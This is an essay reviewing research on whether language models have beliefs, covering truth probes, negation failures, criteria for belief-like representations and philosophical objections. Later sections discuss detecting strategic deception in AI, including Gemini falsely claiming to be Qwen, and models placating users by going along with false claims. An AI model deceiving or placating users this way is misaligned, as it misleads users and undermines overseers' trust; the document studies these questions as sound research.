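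"Still No Lie Detector for Language Models" (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested Azaria and Mitchell's probes, which use a model's internal activations to classify statements as true or false. Azaria and Mitchell's datasets contained statements like "Penguins can fly" but none like "Penguins cannot fly", and the probes stopped working when negated statements were added. On a set of common facts, accuracy dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method, even when the probes had seen other negated statements in training. A probe that had found what the model takes to be true should have handled negated statements easily, since someone who believes that penguins can't fly should reject "Penguins can fly" and accept "Penguins cannot fly".

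Burns and co-authors' method was also fragile when Levinstein and Herrmann rephrased sentences with negations, although it is built on negation. They attribute this to the many properties that satisfy the loss equally well. Training finds one of them, but that one may not separate true from false in a new set of statements. Later variants of the method check for this kind of problem. For example, *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal) measures whether a model's internal states stay consistent when harmful and safe statements are turned into their opposites.

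These results show that the probes failed to measure beliefs, but the models could still have them. Levinstein and Herrmann consider whether the models have beliefs to be an open and largely empirical question.

### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

To make the question testable, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each criterion to some degree, and the more fully it meets them, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief. They look inside the model partly because the usual ways of measuring belief work badly on models. Economists can pay people for accurate forecasts, but a model can't receive the money and may not want it. This reason is weaker now that models book travel and write software,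 which gives researchers more behaviour to observe, but internal evidence is still useful when behaviour has more than one explanation.

Accuracy requires that what the probe reads from the model is mostly true, at least on matters where the model should know the answer. We usually start interpreting a stranger's language the same way, by assuming she is right about obvious matters, such as whether it is raining. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that the beliefs be reasonable, since someone could train a model on lies. They decided against it because reasonableness is much harder to test and because true beliefs better explain why a model succeeds.

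Researchers test for accuracy by applying the probe to settled facts that it wasn't trained on. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B are nearly perfect for simple statements about cities, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe on layer 12 of Llama 3 8B correctly classified 94% of a set of unambiguous truths and lies. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against all four criteria and found that large models were strongly sensitive to truth. Accuracy is therefore the best supported of the four criteria, at least for simple facts.

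On its own, a probe's accuracy is weak evidence that it detects truth. Testing a probe requires statements whose truth is settled, which excludes questions such as whether humans have free will or whether most people benefit from multivitamins. Among the remaining statements, being true nearly always coincides with being easy to verify online and accepted by scientists, so an accurate probe might be detecting either of those properties instead.

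### Coherence and the word "not"

The beliefs that a probe attributes to a model should also fit together. If the probe attributes the belief that the cup is to the left of the plate, it should also attribute the belief that the plate is to the right of the cup. It should also work on combined statements, such as "Madrid is in Spain and Lyon is in France". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the right answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model with coherent beliefs should not be confident both that it is even and that it is odd.

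Bürger and co-authors (2024) proposed an explanation of why probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. They found that truth takes up two dimensions in the model's activations. A general direction, $t_G$, separates true from false whatever the wording. A second direction, $t_P$, depends on polarity, meaning whether the statement is affirmative or negated, and it separates the two groups in opposite ways:

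$$\text{activation} \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here $\mu$ is an average, $\tau$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones.

Suppose that the two directions are at right angles, that the polarity-dependent one is twice as strong, and that the average is zero. A probe trained only on affirmative statements sees true ones at (1, 2) and false ones at (−1, −2), so it learns the weights 1 and 2. It then gives these scores, where a positive score means "true":

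| Statement | Activation | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Madrid is the capital of Spain (true) | (1, 2) | 5 |
| Seville is the capital of Spain (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 |
| Seville is not the capital of Spain (true) | (1, −2) | −3 |
| Madrid is not the capital of Spain (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 |

The probe gets every negated statement wrong, although the activations contain all the information it needs. If the general direction were twice as strong instead, the same procedure would produce a probe that gets all four right.

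Poulis and colleagues found both situations in one model, Llama 3.1 8B. At every layer, they trained probes on affirmative statements about cities and tested them on negated ones. In layers 4 to 10 the AUROC was close to 0, so the probes reversed true and false. At layer 7 the polarity-dependent direction accounted for about 0.38 of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 0.1. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and co-authors had analysed, each accounted for about a third. By the middle layers the general direction was dominant, and the probes handled negation well. The two-dimensional arrangement therefore appears to be a stage in the computation rather than the model's final way of representing truth.

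Bao and colleagues argue that the failures Levinstein and Herrmann attributed to probes came from the models. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, using eight Llama models. With Llama 2 7B, the probes failed on all six topics. They succeeded on four with Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, on five with Llama 3.1 70B, and on all six with a version of the 70B model further trained to follow instructions. The four types of probe performed almost equally well on the more capable models, which suggests that the choice of probe matters less than the model.

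This supports the idea that stronger models represent truth more coherently, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe could pass while making many mistakes. They also examined only one layer per model. For Llama 3.1 8B they chose layer 12, where the polarity-dependent direction is still strong, so some of the failures may be due to the choice of layer rather than the model's weakness.

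They also tested combined statements on Llama 3.1 8B. Probes trained on single statements passed on statements joined with "and" or "or", though for three of the topics they did noticeably better with "and". Mendozza and Søgaard found moderate coherence across models, which they measured partly by using probes on datasets other than those they were trained on. "Moderate" also seems a fair description of how well models meet the criterion as a whole. Stronger models do better, but nobody has shown that the probabilities obtained from a probe are as coherent as those Potash got by asking the best models.

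### One truth direction or several

Uniformity requires the same method of reading the model's beliefs to work on different subjects. A probe that works on the sizes of numbers but not on the locations of cities fails this requirement. A strong result would let researchers train a probe on questions they can answer and use it on questions they can't. Herrmann and Levinstein call the requirement pragmatic because it concerns how useful the representation is to us. A model might track truth with a different pattern for every subject. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of truth.

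Researchers test uniformity by training a probe on one subject or type of task and applying it to another. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) found that truth directions often carried over to new topics, but could differ between closely related sets, such as affirmative and negated statements about cities. A comment under the post *How well do truth probes generalise* reports that, in later experiments for the same paper, probes seemed to carry over better in larger versions of Llama 2. The suggested explanation is that small models represent mostly superficial features of a statement, while larger ones also develop more abstract features such as truth.

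Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple statements and used them to judge answers to trivia questions and to exam questions in 57 subjects. The probes did better than chance on both. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B produced 20 answers to each trivia question, and about 55% of the answers were correct. The probe accepted 80% of all the answers, and 64% of those were correct. This implies that only about 20% of the rejected answers were correct, so the probe was a useful filter. But more than a third of the accepted answers were wrong, and this test can't show whether the model believed them or the probe misread the model.

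Poulis and colleagues varied the difficulty of the task instead of the subject. Their factual tasks ranged from saying which country a city is in to counting how many of five listed cities are in a country, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany". Their arithmetic tasks had one, two or three operations. They tested four models from the Llama and Gemma families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

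Probes trained on the simplest statements worked on negated statements and on pairs joined with "and", but much less well on counting. Training on a harder task didn't solve the problem. A probe trained on counting over two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, little better than guessing. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the activations did distinguish true from false counts, but not in the way the first probe had learned to detect. In arithmetic, probes trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three.

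The arithmetic result may not count against uniformity. The equation (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 is true, but a person who has only just read it has no belief about whether it is true until she works it out. A small model that has only just processed it may not have one either, which would leave nothing for the probe to find. Poulis and colleagues didn't examine what the models would have answered, so we can't tell how often this was why the probe failed. This explanation is less convincing for the lists of cities, since a suitable probe could distinguish the true counts from the false ones.

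Poulis and colleagues trained one set of probes on bare statements and another on the same statements preceded by a question asking whether they were correct. For simple facts, the truth directions found by the two sets were almost at right angles in the early and middle layers, and probes trained on bare statements performed much worse at some layers when the question was present. However, different wordings of the question produced closely aligned directions. The model may process a statement differently when its task is to judge whether the statement is true.

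In the Madrid case, a probe trained on bare statements about capitals might indicate at the end of the conversation that the model now accepts Seville as the capital. This could be because the model's belief changed, or because the argument changed the activations in a way that made the probe inaccurate.

Even without an instruction, context affects how a probe classifies a statement. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) placed supporting or contradicting sentences before a statement and found that truth directions are sensitive to them. A believer should respond to relevant evidence, but the probes' output often also changed when the added sentence should have made no difference.

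Reasoning models raise a further problem because they may write many sentences before answering. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) looks for truth in the activations during that reasoning. A probe was right only about 55% of the time when applied to individual tokens, but more than 69% of the time when applied at the ends of sentences. The study concludes that truth probably has different directions for different patterns of reasoning, so no single probe will suit them all.

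Liu and colleagues (2024) found that probes trained on a single task transferred poorly to others, but that training on more than 40 datasets improved transfer. Mendozza and Søgaard also report that diverse training data gives truth directions that are consistent across domains. This is evidence for a shared direction, though it could also mean that a probe trained on enough varied data learns a compromise between several directions. Uniformity holds for simple facts in capable models, but much less well for difficult tasks and unfamiliar prompts. We don't yet know whether the largest current models do better.

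### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

A probe can find information that has no effect on what the model does. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore require that the model use the representation as a belief when it produces its output. Researchers test this by changing the representation and checking whether the output changes as one would expect from a change of belief.

Suppose someone tells a model that it is raining, that she doesn't want to get wet, and that she can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then shift its internal representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model now recommends the newspaper, they have some evidence that the representation was guiding its advice. If it produces nonsense, they may just have damaged the computation.

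Marks and Tegmark did a simpler version of this. They asked models whether a statement was true or false, and altered the activations along the truth direction while the model processed the statement. This changed the probabilities of "true" and "false" as they expected, and the mass-mean directions had especially strong effects on these probabilities. Something along those directions therefore influences the model's answer. But the answer is itself a report about truth, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same state would affect a decision about umbrellas or trains.

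Schouten and colleagues tested something closer to ordinary reasoning. When they moved a model's representation of a premise along a truth direction, its representation of a conclusion typically moved too. This is roughly what we would expect if the model drew the conclusion from the premise, and it bears on Fodor's requirement as well as on use. Their models had 7 and 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

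Other researchers have intervened on attention heads, the components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Li and colleagues used a method called inference-time intervention. They trained a separate probe for each head, chose the heads whose probes were most accurate, and shifted those heads' activations in the direction of truth to make the model answer more truthfully. Mendozza and Søgaard found that steering activations along the probe directions reliably changed what models did, and that results for individual heads were particularly encouraging. They conclude that, on some standard philosophical accounts such as minimal functionalism, models can have beliefs. This conclusion fits the thin sense of belief better than the robust one, because none of the four criteria requires a model to answer for its mistakes.

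This is stronger evidence that the model uses the representation than a probe's accuracy could provide. It is still much less complete than the evidence for Othello-GPT, where changing one square in the model's representation of the board has definite consequences for which moves are legal. Changing a belief has no such fixed consequences, because its effects also depend on the model's goals.

A convincing test would cover many tasks with known goals. For example, researchers could reverse a model's representation of "Madrid is the capital of Spain" and check whether the model then names a different capital, books a train to a different city and places the embassies somewhere else, while its answers about French cities stay the same. If only its answer to the direct question changed, the representation would look more like a cause of that answer than a belief.

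Even passing that test wouldn't show that the belief persists, because all four criteria concern a model at one moment. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that some of a model's beliefs should perhaps survive new information within a conversation, but leave open whether to make this a further requirement. They are also reluctant to require stability while developers are still changing the weights.

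## Objections to reading internal findings as belief

Researchers who find a truth direction in a model's activations often say they have found what the model believes. They usually cite two results. A probe can distinguish true statements from false ones, so some internal state carries information about truth. Changing that state changes the model's output, so the state also affects what the model does. They conclude that if the state marks "Madrid is the capital of Spain" as true, the model believes that Madrid is the capital.

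This argument needs at least one more premise. A car's fuel sensor carries information about the tank and turns on a warning light, but hardly anyone would say the car believes it is low on fuel. Critics disagree about what else belief requires, and some think language models have it.

### Chalmers's thought log

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) distinguishes concepts from propositions. In Claude 3 Sonnet, an older model, researchers found a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened it, the model talked obsessively about the bridge. But the feature alone doesn't show what the model takes to be true of the bridge. Similarly, if the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

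Besides finding the proposition, researchers have to identify the model's attitude to it. A model could represent that banks often refuse loans to a certain group because it believes this or because it has this as a goal. Chalmers calls the project of identifying both the proposition and the attitude propositional interpretability. Its long-term aim is a thought log, a running list of a system's most important attitudes that a second system infers from the first one's computations. The log of a chess program might contain the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move.

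Chalmers decides what a state represents by looking at information (what normally causes the state) and use (what the state then causes). Current methods tend to start from one of these. For example, Meng and colleagues located the part of a language model that mattered most when it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and changed that part so that the completion became "Rome". The edited model also generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, which is evidence of use. Truth probes start from information and need an intervention, like the one on Othello-GPT, to show use.

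Chalmers doesn't claim that anyone can read a model's beliefs yet. Most probes work only for propositions that researchers chose in advance, and researchers need to know the right answers to train them. Feng and colleagues got further by combining a probe for names, a probe for countries and a probe that detects which name goes with which country. They could then read "Greg lives in Italy" from the activations. But the method works only for a narrow range of sentences, and it isn't obvious how to extend probes to goals or probabilities.

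Chalmers also leaves open whether the attitudes in such a log are mental states. He allows for "generalized" attitudes that even a thermostat could have, and thinks disputes over which of them are really beliefs are at least partly verbal.

### Truth and what usually goes with it

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think that probes are too crude to identify beliefs. They describe researchers as listing the features a belief should have, such as Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria, and then looking for an internal state that has them. Friedman and Duede object that a state could have all these features and still not be a belief.

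A probe trained with the labels "true" and "false" might instead track a property that usually goes with truth, such as being reasonable, common knowledge or widely believed by experts. The choice of labels also mattered in work on Othello-GPT, where researchers got very different results when they labelled the squares "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". The researchers had chosen both sets of labels, and the network could have been sorting the squares in either way, or in some third way.

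One reply is to test the probe on statements where truth and opinion differ. Popular misconceptions can show whether it detects truth or common opinion. Truth is harder to separate from expert opinion, because nobody can list the things that all experts currently get wrong. But experts have no opinion about many ordinary facts, such as whether a particular hotel has two rooms left, which a model may have just read on the hotel's website. If a truth probe works on these facts, it isn't detecting expert opinion. Belinda Li and colleagues used facts of this kind in 2021, when they trained probes to read from a model's activations whether a key was in a chest in a small fictional world. But they trained the probes on that world, so their result doesn't show that a general truth probe would work there.

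Another reply is that tracking expert opinion may be a way of having beliefs. Ana, the travel agent, believes that Madrid is the capital of Spain because atlases and everyone she knows agree that it is. If a model's state follows the experts, and the model books trains and answers questions accordingly, we could say that it believes what experts believe. If the model only kept track of what experts think, as it might for a character in a story, and acted on something else, we would need a different description. To tell which is the case, researchers have to look at how the model uses the state.

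### Believing and accepting

Friedman and Duede mainly worry that a model might accept things without believing them. To accept something, in Bratman's sense, is to treat it as settled for some practical purpose. Like a belief, an accepted proposition affects what someone says and does, can come up in many subjects, and has to fit to some degree with the other things she accepts, so it may pass the usual tests for belief. Philosophers tell the two apart by changing the evidence or the practical stakes. A belief should respond to evidence but not to the stakes alone, whereas acceptance varies with the stakes.

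Suppose a travel assistant is planning a day trip to Toledo. Last month's timetable says that the last train back to Madrid leaves at 21:30, and the assistant has a credence of 0.95 that this is still right. For €5, it can have someone at the station check. If the client misses the train, he will have to pay €20 for a bus. In a second version of the case, the evidence is the same, but missing the train would make him miss a cruise that cost €2,000. Checking is worth the money if

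$$(1 - p) \times L > c$$

where $p$ is the credence, $L$ is the loss from missing the train and $c$ is the cost of checking. The left-hand side is €1 in the first version and €100 in the second, so the assistant should check only in the second.

An assistant that believes the timetable will therefore act differently in the two versions even though its belief stays the same. An assistant that merely accepts the timetable may make the same choices as the first, because it stops taking the time for granted once a cruise depends on it. The decision to check can't distinguish belief from acceptance, but a probe might. Its reading for "the last train leaves at 21:30" should be the same in both versions if it has found a belief, but should fall in the second if it has found acceptance, even though the assistant has learned nothing new about trains.

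The probe might also have found only how plausible the sentence sounds. Half past nine is a plausible time for a last train whether or not anyone has a cruise to catch, so a measure of plausibility wouldn't change with the stakes either. To separate plausibility from belief, we have to change the evidence. Suppose the station replies that engineering work has moved the last train to 15:10, an odd time for a last train.

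| What the probe has found | Reading for "21:30" when the stakes rise | Does it help explain the decision to check? | Reading for "15:10" after the station's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Stays the same | Yes, together with the costs | High |
| Acceptance | Falls | Yes, because the assistant no longer takes the time for granted | High if the assistant now plans around it |
| Mere plausibility | Stays the same | No | Low |

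People's confidence can also shift with the stakes. A nervous traveller may become less sure of a timetable just because a lot depends on it, so a small fall in the reading wouldn't rule out belief.

Friedman and Duede think that designing the data for such a probe would itself be a research task. But Smolin and Wilder's questions about kidney disease come close to the behavioural half of the test, since they changed the stakes of a missed diagnosis while keeping the patient the same. A single degree of belief predicted the strongest models' decisions well. It would have predicted them badly if the models had only accepted that a patient was ill or healthy, and had done so less readily as the stakes rose. This suggests that something belief-like stays fixed when the stakes change, at least when the prompt gives them in figures, but it doesn't show that a truth probe would find it.

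### Sentences that shouldn't matter

Running the Toledo test with a probe is also difficult because the second version has to mention the cruise, and the extra words might change the probe's reading for no good reason. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten and colleagues measured how large such effects can be. In one task, the prompt described a picture with the sentence "Four children are playing in some water", and a probe judged the statement "The children are wet". The description raised the probe's probability, as it should. They then replaced the description with an unrelated one or with random characters.

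When they trained the probe on statements without context, the irrelevant text often changed its reading by about as much as the real description did. Training on statements with context helped, but in Llama 2 7B, irrelevant text still mostly changed the reading by 40% to 80% as much as relevant text did. The Toledo test would therefore need a control, such as a prompt mentioning an equally expensive cruise that leaves a month later. If the probe's reading fell by the same amount in both cases, the stakes didn't cause the drop.

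Another result from Schouten and colleagues bears on acceptance. Suppose someone tells a model that New York is not in the northern hemisphere and then asks in which month the city has its shortest days. The model could rely on that statement or on its own information about New York. The researchers compared two versions of the model OLMo 7B, and the later layers of the one trained to follow instructions depended much more on the statement in the prompt. They suggest that this training makes a model more likely to represent earlier statements as true even when those statements conflict with its own assessment.

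This looks a lot like accepting a claim for the sake of the conversation. If a user has insisted for five messages that the capital of Spain is Seville, a probe may classify "Seville is the capital" as true because the model is going along with the user. The models in this study are small and old, and the strongest current ones may better distinguish accepting a claim from believing it.

The same study's intervention on premises is one of the better replies to these objections. Shifting a premise towards "false" lowered the probability of a conclusion it supported by up to about ten percentage points. A mere correlation between the direction and truth wouldn't explain this effect, so the direction seems to play some part in how the model draws conclusions. However, the effect could be the same if the model accepted the premise without believing it.

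### Beliefs in fragments

Some philosophers think that a person's beliefs are fragmented, so that different situations give her access to different ones. Ana may be able to say at once that a certain client lives in Bilbao, yet not think of him when a colleague asks whether any of her clients live there. Friedman and Duede doubt that a probe could discover fragmented beliefs, since finding them requires watching someone in many situations.

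Language models show similar gaps. After researchers edited a model to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Chalmers also reports that models handle the words "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. He takes such results to mean that the method hasn't found a robust representation of the proposition. A fragmentation theorist could reply that the model has the belief when the question starts from the tower and lacks it when the question starts from the city.

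If that is right, a single probe need not work everywhere. Researchers could train a probe for each kind of situation and test whether its readings predict what the model does there. Some probes trained on varied data carry over from one subject to another, which suggests that not everything is fragmented. But the more fragments we allow, the less we explain by attributing beliefs to the model. If every wording of a question needs a separate belief, attributing beliefs explains no more than listing the model's answers would.

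### Starting from behaviour

Friedman and Duede want researchers to start from behaviour and look inside the model afterwards. They borrow the idea from a 2017 paper in which Krakauer and colleagues criticised other neuroscientists for studying brain circuits without first studying what animals do. Nobody could discover flight by examining an ostrich feather. Researchers first have to notice that birds fly by flapping their wings, and can then ask how feathers help.

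Krakauer and colleagues also describe fish that find objects in the dark by producing an electric field. When two of them meet, each adjusts its field to avoid interfering with the other's. Scientists studied this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. They learned only by watching the fish hunt that signals from prey are narrow, and that wide ones mostly come from other fish. They then applied narrow signals and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

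For a language model, Friedman and Duede treat the conversation as the environment. They propose varying the model's training and standing instructions, the prompts, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it can see, then observing what it writes and which tools it uses. Researchers should prefer severe tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis about it were false. Asking who the last train would strand is a fair start on such a test for belief, if we vary the destinations, costs and wording widely.

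Friedman and Duede give the example of a study by Geng and colleagues, who asked models questions such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, and observed whether the models chose disposable or reusable utensils. The models then debated the question, faced attempts at persuasion, or read about it. Afterwards the models' stated views had often shifted, and their choices shifted too. Friedman and Duede point out that a company could use this result without deciding whether the models have beliefs.

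That is a good reason to do such studies, but it doesn't answer the philosophical question. Behaviour alone can't distinguish a model from Block's imaginary lookup table, so anyone who thinks belief depends on internal workings will still want to look inside. Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods may produce important results, but say they aren't the largest part of the story. Researchers could satisfy both sides by changing an internal state and then observing the model in many situations, but most probing studies so far have done less than this.

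### Believers who don't need a probe

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, also reject the inference from internal findings to belief, although they are sure that language models have beliefs. They start from the ordinary observation that if you ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. Something that does this normally also knows things, reasons and has goals, and they think we should assume that ChatGPT does too unless we find a good reason not to. On their view, failing to find any representation of Paris inside the model need not cast doubt on that assumption.

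Cappelen and Dever argue that finding an internal representation isn't necessary for attributing a mental state. Suppose a woman's brain contains a "Chomsky module" that stores the complicated rules of her grammar. When she talks, she rarely uses it and usually swaps some of the words in sentences she remembers. When her brain has capacity to spare, the module checks the results and corrects her habits. Cappelen and Dever think she follows the rules, even though a scan of her brain while she talks would show only the shortcuts. A linguist who corrected her could even do the module's job from outside her head. By the same reasoning, a model could take a logical step even if no probe finds that step in its activations.

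Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give a simpler example. A chess program may often attack by moving one piece out of another's way, and its opponent can plan for this. But the program may find each such move by searching through possible continuations, with no internal feature that represents this type of attack. A probe would then have no such feature to detect, even though the pattern is, as Dennett would say, real and useful for prediction.

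Cappelen and Dever also deny that finding a mechanism is enough. Researchers sometimes construct the image that most strongly activates part of a network. If it looks like a dog's snout, they may say that the network recognises dogs partly by their snouts. But the image is only an arrangement of pixels, and the researchers are the ones who call it a snout. Cappelen and Dever ask us to imagine that whenever you think about Aristotle, neurons in your brain fire in a pattern shaped like Argentina. This wouldn't show that you were thinking about Argentina.

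The Argentina example is convincing because the pattern's shape has nothing to do with its causes or effects. If the pattern appeared whenever someone mentioned Argentina, and you couldn't name the country's capital when a scientist suppressed it, we would have good reason to say that it represents Argentina, whatever its shape. Chalmers asks for this kind of evidence. Cappelen and Dever can accept it, since they allow that internal data might support conclusions about thought when combined with further philosophical argument. In their heading, they claim that mechanistic interpretability "Can't Help Us Discover Mental States of LLMs", which is a stronger claim than their argument supports.

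Their own method is weak where internal evidence would help most. When the user finally gets the model to say "Seville", ordinary observation doesn't show whether it has changed its mind or is placating him, both of which people do.

### Labelling a lie

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind face this problem in practice. They want a detector for strategic deception, which means trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. To test a detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. But if a model wrongly tells a client that the last train leaves at 23:00, it may be deceiving him or it may be mistaken. To label the example, researchers need to know what the model believes. They can't always tell this from its behaviour, which is partly why they wanted a detector.

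Asking a model a question in one conversation and assuming it has the same belief in another is a common but risky shortcut, as Smith and colleagues show. They told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and it then said that it was Qwen. The shortcut implies that it was lying, since it says it is Gemini in other conversations. But it was very hard to get it to drop the claim without strong contrary evidence or prompts resembling those people use to get around a model's safeguards.

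A different set of prompts gave the opposite result. In one of them, the model was a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asked whether they were safe. Gemini answered with a scene in which the agent snapped to attention and gave his word. With prompts from this set, Gemini almost always identified itself as Gemini when the researchers told it that it could stop role-playing. They conclude that the agent was probably a fictional character, whereas the instruction about Qwen seems to have changed what the model believed about itself. If so, the model was being honest when it falsely said "I am Qwen". The researchers considered whether it was only obeying its instructions, but telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect.

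They follow Dennett in working out an agent's beliefs from what it does and what it wants. We have a good idea of what a dog near unattended food wants. We often don't with a language model, and if it can only talk, its actions are also its assertions, so we can't catch it doing one thing while saying another. Models that use tools give us more evidence, but their behaviour in realistic settings also has more possible explanations. Training a chosen belief into the model doesn't avoid the problem, because researchers still have to check whether the training worked.

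Chalmers has a partial reply. He thinks it natural to say that a model whose answer depends on the prompt makes different judgments at different times. A thought log could record each judgment with its context. The entry "I am Qwen" would then be a correct record of what the model took to be true in that conversation. But researchers couldn't learn from the log which judgment to use as the standard when they ask whether the model is lying.

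One could also train a detector on easy cases and hope that it transfers to hard ones. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but they argue that confirming it had worked would require some hard cases that we can already label.

### Nobody can read beliefs from a brain either

Defenders of belief in language models can point out that people wouldn't meet the same demands. Nobody has a log of a human being's thoughts. Chalmers says we have only piecemeal evidence, mostly from behaviour and occasionally from known links between brain states and attitudes. We don't deny that Ana has beliefs just because no scientist has found the state in her brain that represents Madrid as the capital, shown that it isn't merely a record of what atlases say, and checked that it stays the same when the stakes rise.

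This is a good reply to someone who argues that a model lacks beliefs because probes haven't found them, but it doesn't support the claim that a model has beliefs because a probe seems to have found one. We didn't need a brain scan to be confident that Ana has beliefs, because she is like us and we can judge from what she says and does over many years.

Models are easier to study than brains, since researchers can record everything a model computes and repeat the run with one thing changed. But even a complete record may not show what a model's thoughts are about, because on many theories that depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. In Hilary Putnam's example, another planet has a liquid that looks just like water but is chemically different, and people there who are otherwise just like us are thinking about that liquid when they say "water". Chalmers suggests that a log of a model's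 thoughts could include facts about the surroundings where we know them, and otherwise use descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here".

### Which objections threaten thin belief

A probe may be reading an internal state that tracks expert opinion. This is only a weak objection to attributing thin belief to the model, provided that the model acts on the state as we would expect of a believer. It is a stronger objection to attributing robust belief. If the state's function is to match what experts think, it fulfills that function even when the experts are wrong, and it isn't clear that the norm of truth applies to it.

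Acceptance can threaten attributions of both thin and robust belief. A model that merely accepts the timetable will stop relying on it when more is at stake, even where a fixed credence would still justify relying on it, so if we attribute a belief, we will predict its behaviour wrongly. Where belief and acceptance would lead to the same behaviour, someone who cares only about thin belief has no reason to choose between them. The difference still matters for robust belief, because someone who accepts a claim for the length of a conversation hasn't committed herself to defending it afterwards.

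Fragmentation mostly counts against robust belief, which has to persist across situations. It is compatible with thin belief as long as the fragments are large enough to be useful for prediction. Schouten and colleagues' finding about irrelevant sentences counts against the probes. It would count against thin belief only if the same sentences also changed the model's behavior.

Cappelen and Dever's argument doesn't count against either kind of belief, since it concerns only how we find out about them. The problem of labelling deception is more fundamental, because it arises even for people who accept Dennett's account. If two sets of beliefs and desires predict everything a model does equally well, there may be no fact about whether it lied to the client about the train.
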